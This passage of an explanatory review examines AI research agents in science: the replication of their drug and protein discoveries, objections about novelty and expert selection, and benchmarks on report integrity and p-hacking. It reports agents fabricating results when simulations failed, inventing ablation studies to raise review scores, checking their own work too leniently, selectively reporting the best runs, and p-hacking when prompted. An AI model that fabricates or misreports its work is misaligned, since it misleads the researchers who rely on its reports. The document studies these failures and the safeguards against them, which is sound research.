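| Result | Worked, out of those tested | Who ran the test | Furthest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
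| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 3 of 5 | Co-Scientist's team | Active in one assay |
| Co-Scientist, liver targets | 3 targets proposed | Stanford collaborators | Active in one model of the liver |
| Robin, ripasudil | Best of 10 in its round | FutureHouse | Active in one assay, with added work in primary cells |
| Virtual Lab nanobodies | 2 of 92 | The project's own collaborators | Active in one assay |
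| Biomni, cloning | 1 of 1 | Biomni's team | Not a discovery |
| Chalmers yeast study | 3 of 9 | The team's own robotic laboratory | Active in one assay; arginine build-up also measured |
| OpenAI proteins | About 11% | Reported by OpenAI | Active in one assay |

The lack of published independent replications could mean that nobody has tried, or that someone tried, failed and did not report it. The OpenAI results are also only weeks old, so outsiders have had little chance to repeat them.

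The closest thing to outside support for Robin's result is a 2021 study of the class of drug it chose, ROCK inhibitors. Mao and Finnemann, who had no part in Robin, published evidence that blocking ROCK restores swallowing in retinal cells that lack a receptor they normally need for it. Their work came before Robin's and did not involve ripasudil, so it is not a replication. It makes Robin's result more believable, but it also leads to the first common objection.

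### "It was already in the literature"

Critics of Robin called its discovery obvious in retrospect. Robin's literature search had found a paper in which Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, helped retinal cells from human donors engulf material. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which blood vessels grow where they should not. Ripasudil was a natural next candidate because it also blocks ROCK and doctors already use it in people's eyes.

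In a commentary covered by Clinical Laboratory International (2026), the computational biologist Olivier Elemento extends the complaint beyond Robin, arguing that the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers largely recombine known facts. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls them "largely straightforward" proposals that a particular drug will work for a particular disease.

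FutureHouse's team conceded in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the result was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. But the team said that, to its knowledge, nobody else had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, added that patients would benefit however obvious the idea was.

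People often miss obvious connections between known facts for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that scientists understood well by 2010. They took another decade to find that it protects hearing, although this effect follows directly from how the drug works. Recombining known facts is useful if agents can shorten such delays.

In what seemed a cleaner test of originality, Co-Scientist started with more of the answer than early accounts implied. It had to explain how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, and its leading answer matched results that a team at Imperial College London had obtained but not yet published. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had received an earlier paper by the same team, which described how these elements take tails from viruses to spread. Co-Scientist still had to make the last inference,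 which the team had taken years to reach.

This objection partly helps the agents when it comes to verification, because a hypothesis that follows from earlier papers is more likely to be true before anyone tests it, which makes a positive result more credible. Robin's idea about KL001 and the circadian clock appears to be newer than its idea about ripasudil, so it needs more evidence. But the earlier papers may be wrong. Many published cancer findings have failed to replicate, so an agent that combines two published claims may be relying on at least one that would not hold up if repeated.

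### "People picked the winners"

The other objection is that humans chose what to test, so the success rate is partly theirs. It applies most clearly to Co-Scientist, because cancer specialists sifted its proposed leukaemia drugs before any were tested in the laboratory. Those specialists might have picked three good drugs out of five from any sensible list. Google replies that Co-Scientist is meant to be used with a scientist involved. That is a fair defence of the product, but it means the three-out-of-five success rate measures the experts and the agent together, and nobody can tell how much the agent added.

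Robin's case is less clear. AACR reports that experts judged which of its hypotheses were most feasible. Ghareeb and colleagues write that they took the top five drugs from Robin's own ranking, which would have left people much less choice. But experts had already influenced that ranking, because the team had asked them to compare pairs of Robin's proposals and used their choices to write the instructions for the language model that did the ranking. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten also appeared in the experts' top ten. When comparisons were repeated, the model picked the same winner 88 percent of the time and the experts 61 percent. The model's greater consistency is useful but doesn't show that it judged better, because a fixed bias would also produce consistent choices.

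The Chalmers system, by contrast, selected hypotheses by their statistical weight, and people mostly checked that the experiments were safe. Its result of three out of nine is therefore the clearest measure of an agent's own choices. That is well below Co-Scientist's three out of five, but the two results involve different organisms and different kinds of prediction, so the gap does not measure what the experts contributed.

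A laboratory could measure that directly by testing coded samples from three groups of drugs: the agent's top choices, choices that experts made without the agent, and drugs drawn at random from the same approved list. Nobody would learn which drug came from which group until the measurements were finished. Five drugs per group would be too few, because three successes in one group and one in another would give a p-value of about 0.5. If the true success rates were 60 and 20 percent, the laboratory would need about 25 drugs in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

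## Do agents invent or misreport results?

A count such as three successful drugs out of five is only useful if the report matches what happened in the laboratory. In tests of computational research, most agents have produced reports that did not match their own records, although the best recent model did much better. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from physics, materials science and machine learning, with only scattered cases from biology.

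### Four kinds of false report

A report on the yeast experiment could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The plate reader jams, and the agent reports a growth rate that nobody measured | No readings exist for that run |
| Misattribution | The agent gives the growth rate of the solvent-only cultures as that of the treated ones | The label beside the number in the results file |
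| Claiming work that was not done | The report describes three repeats, but the robot ran two | A count of the plate reader's files |
| Describing a method other than the one run | The report gives the temperature as 30°C, but the incubator was at 37°C | The incubator's own log |

A reader can correct a misattributed number by looking up the right one, but replacing a fabricated number requires a new experiment. If a report misstates the temperature used in an experiment, all its results may be accurate and another laboratory's attempt to replicate them may still fail.

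### 21 passes out of 135

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on the same 15 open research problems. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to an existing paper, proposed by a scientist who had worked on that paper. Nearly all of these scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. The topics included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every problem needed only computation. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. It had no time limit and could return to its work up to five times. The instructions stated all the grading conditions, so hidden rules cannot explain the agents' failures.

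A judge based on the model GPT-6-Astra graded every submitted paper four times. Only 21 of the 135 papers met every integrity criterion. GPT-6-Astra, which also competed as an agent, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. If papers could miss up to a tenth of the criteria, 31 would pass, but still none from those six agents.

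Most of the 114 failing submissions failed in more than one way. In 90, the paper did not match its code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the paper claimed completed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented typed-in values as computed results.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agents also checked their own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then based its completion check on that program's list, so the check reported "41/41" runs complete. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it compared its results with the robot's queue, because that comparison would not detect a planned experiment that was never queued.

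### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the benchmark's 540 judgments, four for each submission, by criterion. Submissions failed criteria that compared the paper with the code 52 percent of the time, those that traced numbers to the records 38 percent of the time, and those aimed at plain cheating, such as hard-coded values, about 1 percent of the time. In a typical mismatch, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten runs when the agent had done nine.

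The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source there. After correcting for how they had picked the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another credited its new method with the score of the older method it was meant to beat. The six numbers without a source may not be inventions, because some came from earlier literature and others may be calculations that the agent never saved.

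The four-in-five estimate may be too high, because large result files contain almost any number. When the team deliberately changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88 percent of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and could be labeled "misattributed". For instance, one paper's multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The older method's score is a more convincing example, since that number belonged to a closely related result. The study clearly shows that agents' papers don't match their records, but it is weaker evidence that the mismatched numbers came from real results.

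### A checker that looks at labels

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers in this study. The team's claim-to-evidence checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files.

Suppose a paper gives the "treated yeast growth rate" as 0.312. The results file contains 0.3118, labelled "treated growth rate", and 0.312, labelled "blank well density". Both match after rounding. The checker then takes the set of words around the claim, C, and the set of words labelling each entry, E, and scores their overlap:

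|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The first entry shares three words with the claim. Together, the two sets contain four different words, and C has four words, so the score is 3 / (2 × 2), or 0.75. The second entry shares no words and scores zero. Real passages are longer and score lower, so the team set the pass mark at 0.12.

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the number being checked, such as 0.310 and 0.314. It certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy. This step guards against false matches in files with many similar results and labels, where even an invented number might appear beside a plausible label. In a separate set of deliberately wrong values, it reduced the share that the checker certified from 19 percent to 1.3 percent.

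The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results. The annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source, so the checker's precision was 92 percent. A plain search for the value had a precision of 76 percent, barely above the 75 percent that accepting every result would have given.

However, the checker certifies only about 23 percent of the results in a paper, and "not verified" usually doesn't mean "false". In the sample that the team held back for a final test, annotators traced 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers to the right source. The checker often misses a good number because its sentence contains several others, or because the label in the file is too generic. A certificate shows only that a number matches the agent's records. If a script had swapped the treated and untreated columns before saving the growth rates, the checker would certify the wrong answer.

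The team also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two methods work best together, since both accepted 52 of the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6-Astra was both the official judge and the highest-scoring agent, so favouritism is a concern. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own maker, but the difference in leniency between makers could be due to chance.

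No human expert settled the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. The figure of 21 passes out of 135 submissions is best read as one judge's count. Even if twice as many submissions deserved to pass, more than two-thirds would still fail.

The checker uses no language model, so it provides a partial test of the official judge. On the 99 submissions it could process, it certified an average of 76 percent of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's, against 8 to 17 percent for each of the other agents. Only four of the 99 submissions were GPT-6-Astra's. Claude Opus 5.5 was unusual in receiving a high integrity score from the judge but having only 14 percent of its numbers certified. The team's hypothesis is that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly but was careless with the others, which the judge could miss because it had only two or three number-tracing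 criteria per paper.

### How fabrication starts

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers from the text alone. The best agent scored 34 percent, and none fully reproduced any paper. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fabricated results using a simplified formula, typed-in values or a hand-fitted curve, and saved them in the correct format so the output file looked like that of a working simulation.

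In one case, the agent wrote what seemed to be a complete simulation of a quantum system, but the scripts that produced the figures never used it. They drew the curves from a decay formula with preset constants, and several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The equivalent in a yeast laboratory would be an agent that fills in a textbook growth curve when the plate reader jams.

The task instructions had forbidden hard-coded output. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents gradually stopped following this rule over long sessions. This is plausible, but they do not report testing it, for example by repeating the rule later in the run.

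A fixed rule also proved too weak in a machine-learning study, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025). The study's system reads a published paper, runs experiments to improve on its method, and writes a new paper, which AI reviewers criticise. Some reviewers asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The experiments had already finished, but the writing agent often responded by inventing the studies, and its review score went up.

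Miyai and colleagues added the instruction "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS", but the agent still invented some. Giving it a clear, detailed summary of the real results helped more. Even so, at least two of the three papers they selected described side experiments that nobody had run. Reviewers are less likely to notice invented results in side experiments than in the main ones. For one topic, the drafts with the highest review scores contained more false numbers and claims than the draft the team chose. A laboratory that picked agents' reports by review score could therefore favour those with invented results.

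Both studies used older models than the best performers in *Into the Unknown*, so their fabrication may have become less common since.

An agent can also depart from a method when nothing has gone wrong. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin et al., 2026) describes an agent that analysed the water balance of river basins and left out a required correction for land area without reporting it. The result was within a few percent of the right answer, so it passed a visual check. In another session, an agent lost access to one climate dataset, substituted another and logged the change. The substitution altered what the analysis meant, but a careful reader could find it in the log.

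### Cases from biology

The clearest biological example is a review that pools the results of several animal feeding trials. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how an agent running on MiniMax-M3 found that one trial's data tables were unreadable images. It wrote code that "reconstructed" the animals' average weight gains from an assumed baseline and scraps of text, then used them to calculate effect sizes and p-values, including a significant harm at the 15 percent dose (p = 0.047). These results were falsely precise because some of the inputs had never been measured. The paper classes this as a borderline case, since other inputs were genuine and the agent had labelled the step a reconstruction. It also reports that such inventions were rare.

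Two larger tests show how often similar failures appear in computational biology, though neither gives a rate of fabrication. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models redo the analyses of 20 published studies from raw data and required them to disclose every substitution and skipped step. An AI judge labelled the failures, and the label "synthetic or placeholder output" was more common in the lowest-scoring runs. This fits the pattern in physics, where agents invented results after an analysis failed, but made-up data would also lower a run's score by itself. The label covers empty values too, so it can include agents that handed in an empty table without deceiving anyone.

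*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) included the same label when classifying failed attempts by 12 models to analyse biological datasets. The label made up 20 percent of the failure labels for Grok 4.3 and at most 7 percent for any other model. Grok 4.3 also stood out for writing whole answers from memory. An AI judge again assigned the labels, and the researchers did not test it against human annotators.

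Most models more often replaced the requested criterion or procedure with their own. For example, an agent tested a list of candidate genes it had written itself instead of the whole dataset. This is misreporting only if the agent then says it used the requested method. *OmicsBench* graded the answers without comparing them with a written report.

Some doubtful numbers fit none of these categories. Robin's analysis agent reported a 7.5-fold effect that is disputed, but nothing suggests that it invented the number or took it from the wrong experiment. Checking the agent's records might not have revealed a problem.

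### When an instrument writes the raw file

In the computational studies, the agents could usually write to the files that held their results. A plate reader writes its own file, which makes fabrication harder if the agent cannot edit or replace that file. The agent could still invent values later, for instance by making up a reading for a failed well before fitting the growth curve, so someone has to compare the processed table with the raw readings.

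Misattribution may become easier, because the plate reader's file might show that well B3 had a density of 0.312 but not what B3 contained. The contents are listed in the plate map, which the agent may have written itself. If the map swaps two columns, the conclusion is backwards even though every reading is authentic. The claim-to-evidence checker would have trouble detecting this error, because "B3" has no words in common with "treated yeast".

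False claims about the amount of work should be easier to catch, since three runs on the plate reader ought to leave three dated files. But steps that people do by hand, such as thawing a reagent or washing cells, may leave no record.

The circumstances that led to fabrication in *PRBench* could also be more common in a wet lab. An agent can often rerun failed code in minutes, but a failed culture may waste days and reagents. Fa and Culjak add that a data-analysis agent has no direct access to the experiment behind its data. More analysis therefore does not necessarily make its report of the biology more accurate.

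All of this is inference. By early December 2026, no published count of false claims by agents directing wet-lab work had turned up.

### Error, pressure or deception

An agent's files seldom show why a report is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to poor record-keeping, which they compare to human carelessness. A program that recalculates p-values found at least one inconsistency in about half of the published psychology papers it examined. One way to test the comparison is to check the direction of the agent's errors, since honest mistakes should weaken its case about as often as they strengthen it. The team's labels do not record direction, so the question remains open.

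The evidence for pressure as a cause is stronger. Pressure here means only that the task required something the agent could not honestly supply, such as a working simulation or an ablation study that nobody had run. Fabrication in both *PRBench* and the Jr. AI Scientist project followed such requirements. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same impossible task and telling only some of them that reporting failure is acceptable. If fabrication largely disappeared among those agents, pressure would be the likely cause.

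A false report is deception only if the agent had the truth available and reported something else in order to mislead. Language models are capable of this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models strategically misreported their own actions under pressure. They also cite a 2026 study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs and barely mentioned it, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice. That is a form of selective reporting, which the next section covers. The feeding-trial case is harder to classify. The agent had just learned that it could not read the data, but in its code it called the numbers a reconstruction. Transcripts cannot always show whether an agent meant to mislead, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

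Why an agent misreports a result matters a great deal for choosing safeguards, though it hardly matters to a biologist deciding whether to believe one growth rate. Better record-keeping can prevent slips, and Miyai and colleagues report far fewer copying errors after their software began turning results into tables automatically. Accepting "the experiment failed" as finished work might reduce the pressure to invent a result. Neither would stop an agent that set out to deceive, because it could also falsify its own logs. Catching such an agent would require instrument files that it cannot change.

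## Do agents search for significant results, and how can false positives be limited?

An agent's report can match its records and still mislead readers if the agent ran fifty analyses and reported only the one that gave a significant result. Agents do search this way, especially when a user hints at the answer they want. Rules fixed before the analysis can remove most of the resulting false positives, but they also make agents miss real effects. Most of the evidence comes from social science, finance and product testing, and only a little comes from biology.

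### Twenty chances to be wrong

An agent can p-hack without doing anything dishonest. Suppose it compares twelve yeast cultures treated with compound X with twelve untreated ones and gets a p-value of 0.20. It notices an odd culture, drops it and gets 0.11. It then decides that the first two hours of readings are too noisy, leaves them out and gets 0.04. An expert could defend both changes, but if the first p-value had been 0.04, the agent probably wouldn't have made either.

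If an agent tests 20 harmless compounds in separate experiments, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one is 64 percent. That chance is 23 percent with five compounds and over 99 percent with 100.

An agent can also run 20 analyses on a single compound by combining two measures of growth, five time windows and two rules for outliers. With a significance threshold of 5 percent, 20 independent tests would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. These analyses share most of their data, so the chance is lower, though usually still well above 5 percent.

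Picking the best of several runs has a similar effect. Agents did this with little disclosure in the 2026 study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite. If 20 runs differ only by random noise, the best will on average beat the typical run by nearly two standard deviations. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists such selective reporting among four pitfalls to test for in AI systems that do research.

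### Opposite conclusions from one survey

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey, which recorded people's blood vitamin D levels and scores on a depression questionnaire. They told Agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and Agent B to find no link. Both agents could decide whom to include, which other factors to adjust for and how to score depression, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

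Agent A reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (p = 0.0006). Agent B reported that scores were 0.0005 points higher for every extra nanomole per litre (p = 0.855) and concluded that there was no evidence of a link.

The agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. Agent B's estimate is +0.005 per 10 nanomoles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. Agent A's estimate falls just inside that interval, which is more than twice as wide as Agent A's own. Agent B found no link partly because its analysis was less precise. Even Agent A's effect is tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The experiment shows that agents can reach opposite conclusions on request, but not how often they would, because it reports only one result for each goal.

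### Verdicts that change while the estimates stay put

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that examined the agents' estimates separately from their verdicts. Claude Code and Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed.

With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10 percent of runs. When it was prompted to look for supportive findings, that rose to 90 percent, although its estimates hardly changed. It did this by leaving out the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates (for example, that four of six must be significant), not by adopting a looser one.

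In the neutral runs, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, and about 19 percent of them gave results that significantly supported the hypothesis. It therefore had roughly ten supportive results to choose from in a typical run, even though most of the models showed no significant effect. People's conclusions can also differ from their results. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

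Agents can also accept weak evidence when nobody pressures them to find a result. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated stock returns and asked whether they could build a model to predict later returns better than the historical average does. In 110 of the samples, the returns were not predictable, but the agents claimed success in 16 to 44 percent of them. A conventional test, corrected for the number of predictors it tried, gave a false positive in 8 percent. The instructions set no standard of evidence, so these rates reflect what the agents considered good enough.

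Two of the agents also detected more of the real signals than the conventional test, but probably only because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test to give as many false positives as each agent, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over it, and the fourth agent did worse.

The results of these studies differ on how easily a prompt can sway an agent. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration outlook, which changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. In Liu's study, which added one sentence about earlier research to the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 32 percent of samples when the sentence said that prediction was very unlikely to work, and in 61 percent when it said that research had found a real signal.

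One possible reason is that an outlook is only an opinion, while earlier research is evidence that a careful analyst should consider. That would justify some of the shift, but the sentence was unrelated to what each sample contained, and the optimistic version also led to more false positives.

Similar behaviour has appeared in everyday use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret trials of product changes. Fixed code computes every number in the agent's reports, which guards against invented results, but in some sessions the agent still suggested p-hacking, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. One user told it that the result would become significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to drop that date. Daley and colleagues do not report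 how often the agent complied with such requests.

### One test, but the wrong one

An agent can also get a false positive from a single test if it picks the wrong one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark built from 425 problems in economics, biology and medicine. Each problem gives the agent a question and a dataset but does not name a statistical method.

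In one example, the agent had to decide whether the number of mutations in a tumour sample was related to its proportion of cancer cells. A few extreme samples made the relationship look highly significant in a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. GPT-5.4 noticed these outliers but used linear regression anyway. A test that uses only the rank order of the samples, which reduces the influence of outliers, found no significant relationship.

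Miao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Fisher-R1, on simulated problems with known answers. Its success rate on P-Bench was 21 percent higher, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and it also beat GPT-5.4. Both comparison models are older than the best current ones. P-Bench compares each p-value with the one from a single reference analysis, so it may mark some defensible alternatives as wrong. The tumour case is a clearer error, because the agent had seen the warning signs.

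### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent. Small experiments can be unable to reach this threshold if the test works by reassigning labels, as in the first yeast example. With four treated and four untreated cultures, such a test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03, so the experiment would need at least six cultures in each group. The common t-test has no such minimum, but it assumes that the measurements roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with so few cultures.

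A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of hits that are false. To hold it at 5 percent across 20 tests, the agent ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. It keeps every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, this method keeps four results and Bonferroni keeps one. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* that this rate is a good measure of how much follow-up work would be wasted. Limiting it therefore suits a laboratory that plans to retest its hits.

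Both methods need an accurate count of the tests, which a plan may not provide. In the immigration study, Claude Code planned about 20 models per run but ran 53. An automatic log of every test would give the right number. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that goes further, with code that checks for multiple comparisons and for hypotheses written after the results were known. The system produced a paper in all 36 trial cases, but that does not show how many of its findings were false.

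Even a complete log of tests can omit part of the search. If an agent plots twelve genes and tests only the one with the largest difference, the log will contain one test. Meta therefore audits whole sessions for signs of searching, such as exclusions added after the results were visible.

Another option is to tell the agent to correct for its own search. In one added sentence, Liu told agents to claim success only if they could reject "no predictability" at the 5 percent level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table shows how often the agents claimed success.

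| Agent | No signal, without the rule | No signal, with the rule | Real signal, without the rule | Real signal, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the rule was worth using if false alarms do serious harm. Without it, a claim of success roughly doubled the odds that a signal was real (74 divided by 34). With it, a claim multiplied those odds by about 15, although that figure rests on only three false positives. Under the rule, the two GPT models claimed success so rarely that they found only 6 and 15 percent of real signals, while a conventional test set to a 1 percent false-positive rate would have found about 25 percent. A laboratory could avoid this unpredictability by having a fixed program, rather than the agent, apply the rule.

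### Hiding data and fixing the plan

A laboratory can also hold out part of its data. The agent explores the rest, chooses one analysis and runs it once on the held-out part. If it tries ten analyses on the held-out data and reports the best, it is again searching for a significant result. Splitting the data also leaves fewer samples for each step, so weak but real effects may fail the final test. Liu notes that even a genuine predictor can be less accurate than the historical average over 360 months of held-out data.

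The hidden data must also be separate from the rest. In an earlier version of Liu's simulation, the random movements came from a limited pool of real market data, and some of the agents' models used repeated sequences to predict the next return. Information could leak in a similar way in a biology dataset if samples from one mouse ended up in both the hidden data and the rest. Even a clean split cannot expose an error in the experiment itself, because the error would affect both parts equally.

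Preregistration means filing the hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and statistical test before collecting the data. This suits a wet lab because the agent can file its plan before the robot starts. It offers little protection for public data, which an agent could analyse many times before registering the analysis that gave a significant result. The plan should also define which results would count as support, because Claude Code left that rule out. The agent can still run other analyses if it reports them as exploratory.

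Preregistration may not prevent p-hacking when a language model produces the measurements, for instance by sorting patients' notes into categories. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the categories give the desired result, then register that prompt. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to use the first suitable model released after the plan is registered, so that researchers cannot test prompts on it beforehand.

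Repeating an analysis on another model can expose false positives. This was tested on two tasks with no real effect to find: spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which people had presumably written, and judging which of two days of meals contained fewer calories. When a prompt or setting produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the meals. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false effects disappeared.

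The result for the meals is hard to interpret because the threshold for a false effect was low. A model counted as showing a false effect if it picked the second day in at least 53 percent of pairs. With 100 pairs, random guessing would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. Some of the false effects may therefore have been due to chance, and a new model would be unlikely to repeat those. Thomas and colleagues report that the protection remained substantial in several stress tests, but it applies only to the model's labels, and an agent could still try many statistical tests on them.

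### Reporting every defensible analysis, or trying to break the claim

An agent can run and report all the defensible analyses instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. For the vitamin D survey, readers would see both agents' results and many between them. This used to take too long for most researchers, but agents can do it quickly.

However, readers may not know what to conclude from these analyses. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that this problem will become more important as agents produce more of them. In the neutral immigration runs, about 77 percent of Claude Code's models showed no significant effect, 19 percent favoured the hypothesis and 4 percent went against it. Those percentages are not a statistical test, because the models overlap, and an agent could shift them by adding near-copies of one model.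 Someone also has to decide which analyses are defensible.

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which a claim based only on existing data is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent that produced the claim would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove it. Journals would require a runnable analysis, which reviewers could use their own agents to challenge. Researchers could once excuse skipping such checks because they took too long, but agents can now run them at almost no cost. Claims that survive would still count as hypotheses until someone tests them in a new experiment.

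In their own vitamin D experiment, Agent B made a link disappear because its instructions told it to. A hostile reviewer's agent could do the same to a real effect, and an author's agent could choose checks that its claim would easily pass. Attempts at refutation therefore also need rules fixed in advance.

### POPPER: adding up evidence from several tests

Huang and colleagues built POPPER, a system in which agents test one hypothesis in several ways and stop when they have enough evidence. It works as follows:

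1. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns in the available data, but not the values.
2. It criticises and improves the proposal, and a second language model rejects tests that are not closely tied to the hypothesis.
3. Another agent writes and runs the code for the test, then reports a p-value.
4. The software converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
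5. If the total is high enough, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet pays back £1 or less on average. Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next test. Under a true null hypothesis, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. Rejecting the null hypothesis when the product reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate to at most 5 percent. Ordinary p-values don't limit the error rate in this way when a researcher keeps adding tests until one is significant.

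One formula for the conversion is e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives e = 5, which is not enough alone, but two successive tests with p = 0.01 give 5 × 5 = 25, which passes the threshold of 20. A p-value of 1 gives e = 0.5 and halves the running product. The flexibility of this approach makes it less sensitive. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, would turn the same two results of p = 0.01 into a much stronger p-value of about 0.001.

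In Huang and colleagues' example, POPPER tested whether the gene *ZAP70* regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. They allowed a 10 percent error rate, so the total had to reach 10.

| Round | What POPPER looked for | p-value | e-value | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between the *ZAP70* protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
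| 2 | *ZAP70* activity that rises and falls with that of genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Inherited variants that affect both *ZAP70* and the pathway | None | None | None |
| 4 | Rare *ZAP70* variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final total is half the product of the three e-values, though either figure would pass. The software may have counted the third round, which produced no p-value, as 0.5.

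To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that any real relationship disappeared. POPPER wrongly accepted 8.2 percent of hypotheses about interleukin-2, 8.5 percent of those about another immune protein and 10.3 percent of a mixed set from six fields. The last figure is slightly over the 10 percent limit, but within the variation between runs. POPPER accepted 58 to 64 percent of the hypotheses the researchers counted as true. Nine human specialists had similar error rates on a small set of the interleukin-2 tasks and took almost ten times as long.

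The mathematical guarantee holds only if every test is relevant and every p-value is valid. The error rate for interleukin-2 rose to 34 percent without the relevance check, and to 78 percent when a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole system. Shuffling may also make the test too easy, because it removes misleading patterns along with real ones. For example, two genes in real data can be active together just because the same type of cell uses both.

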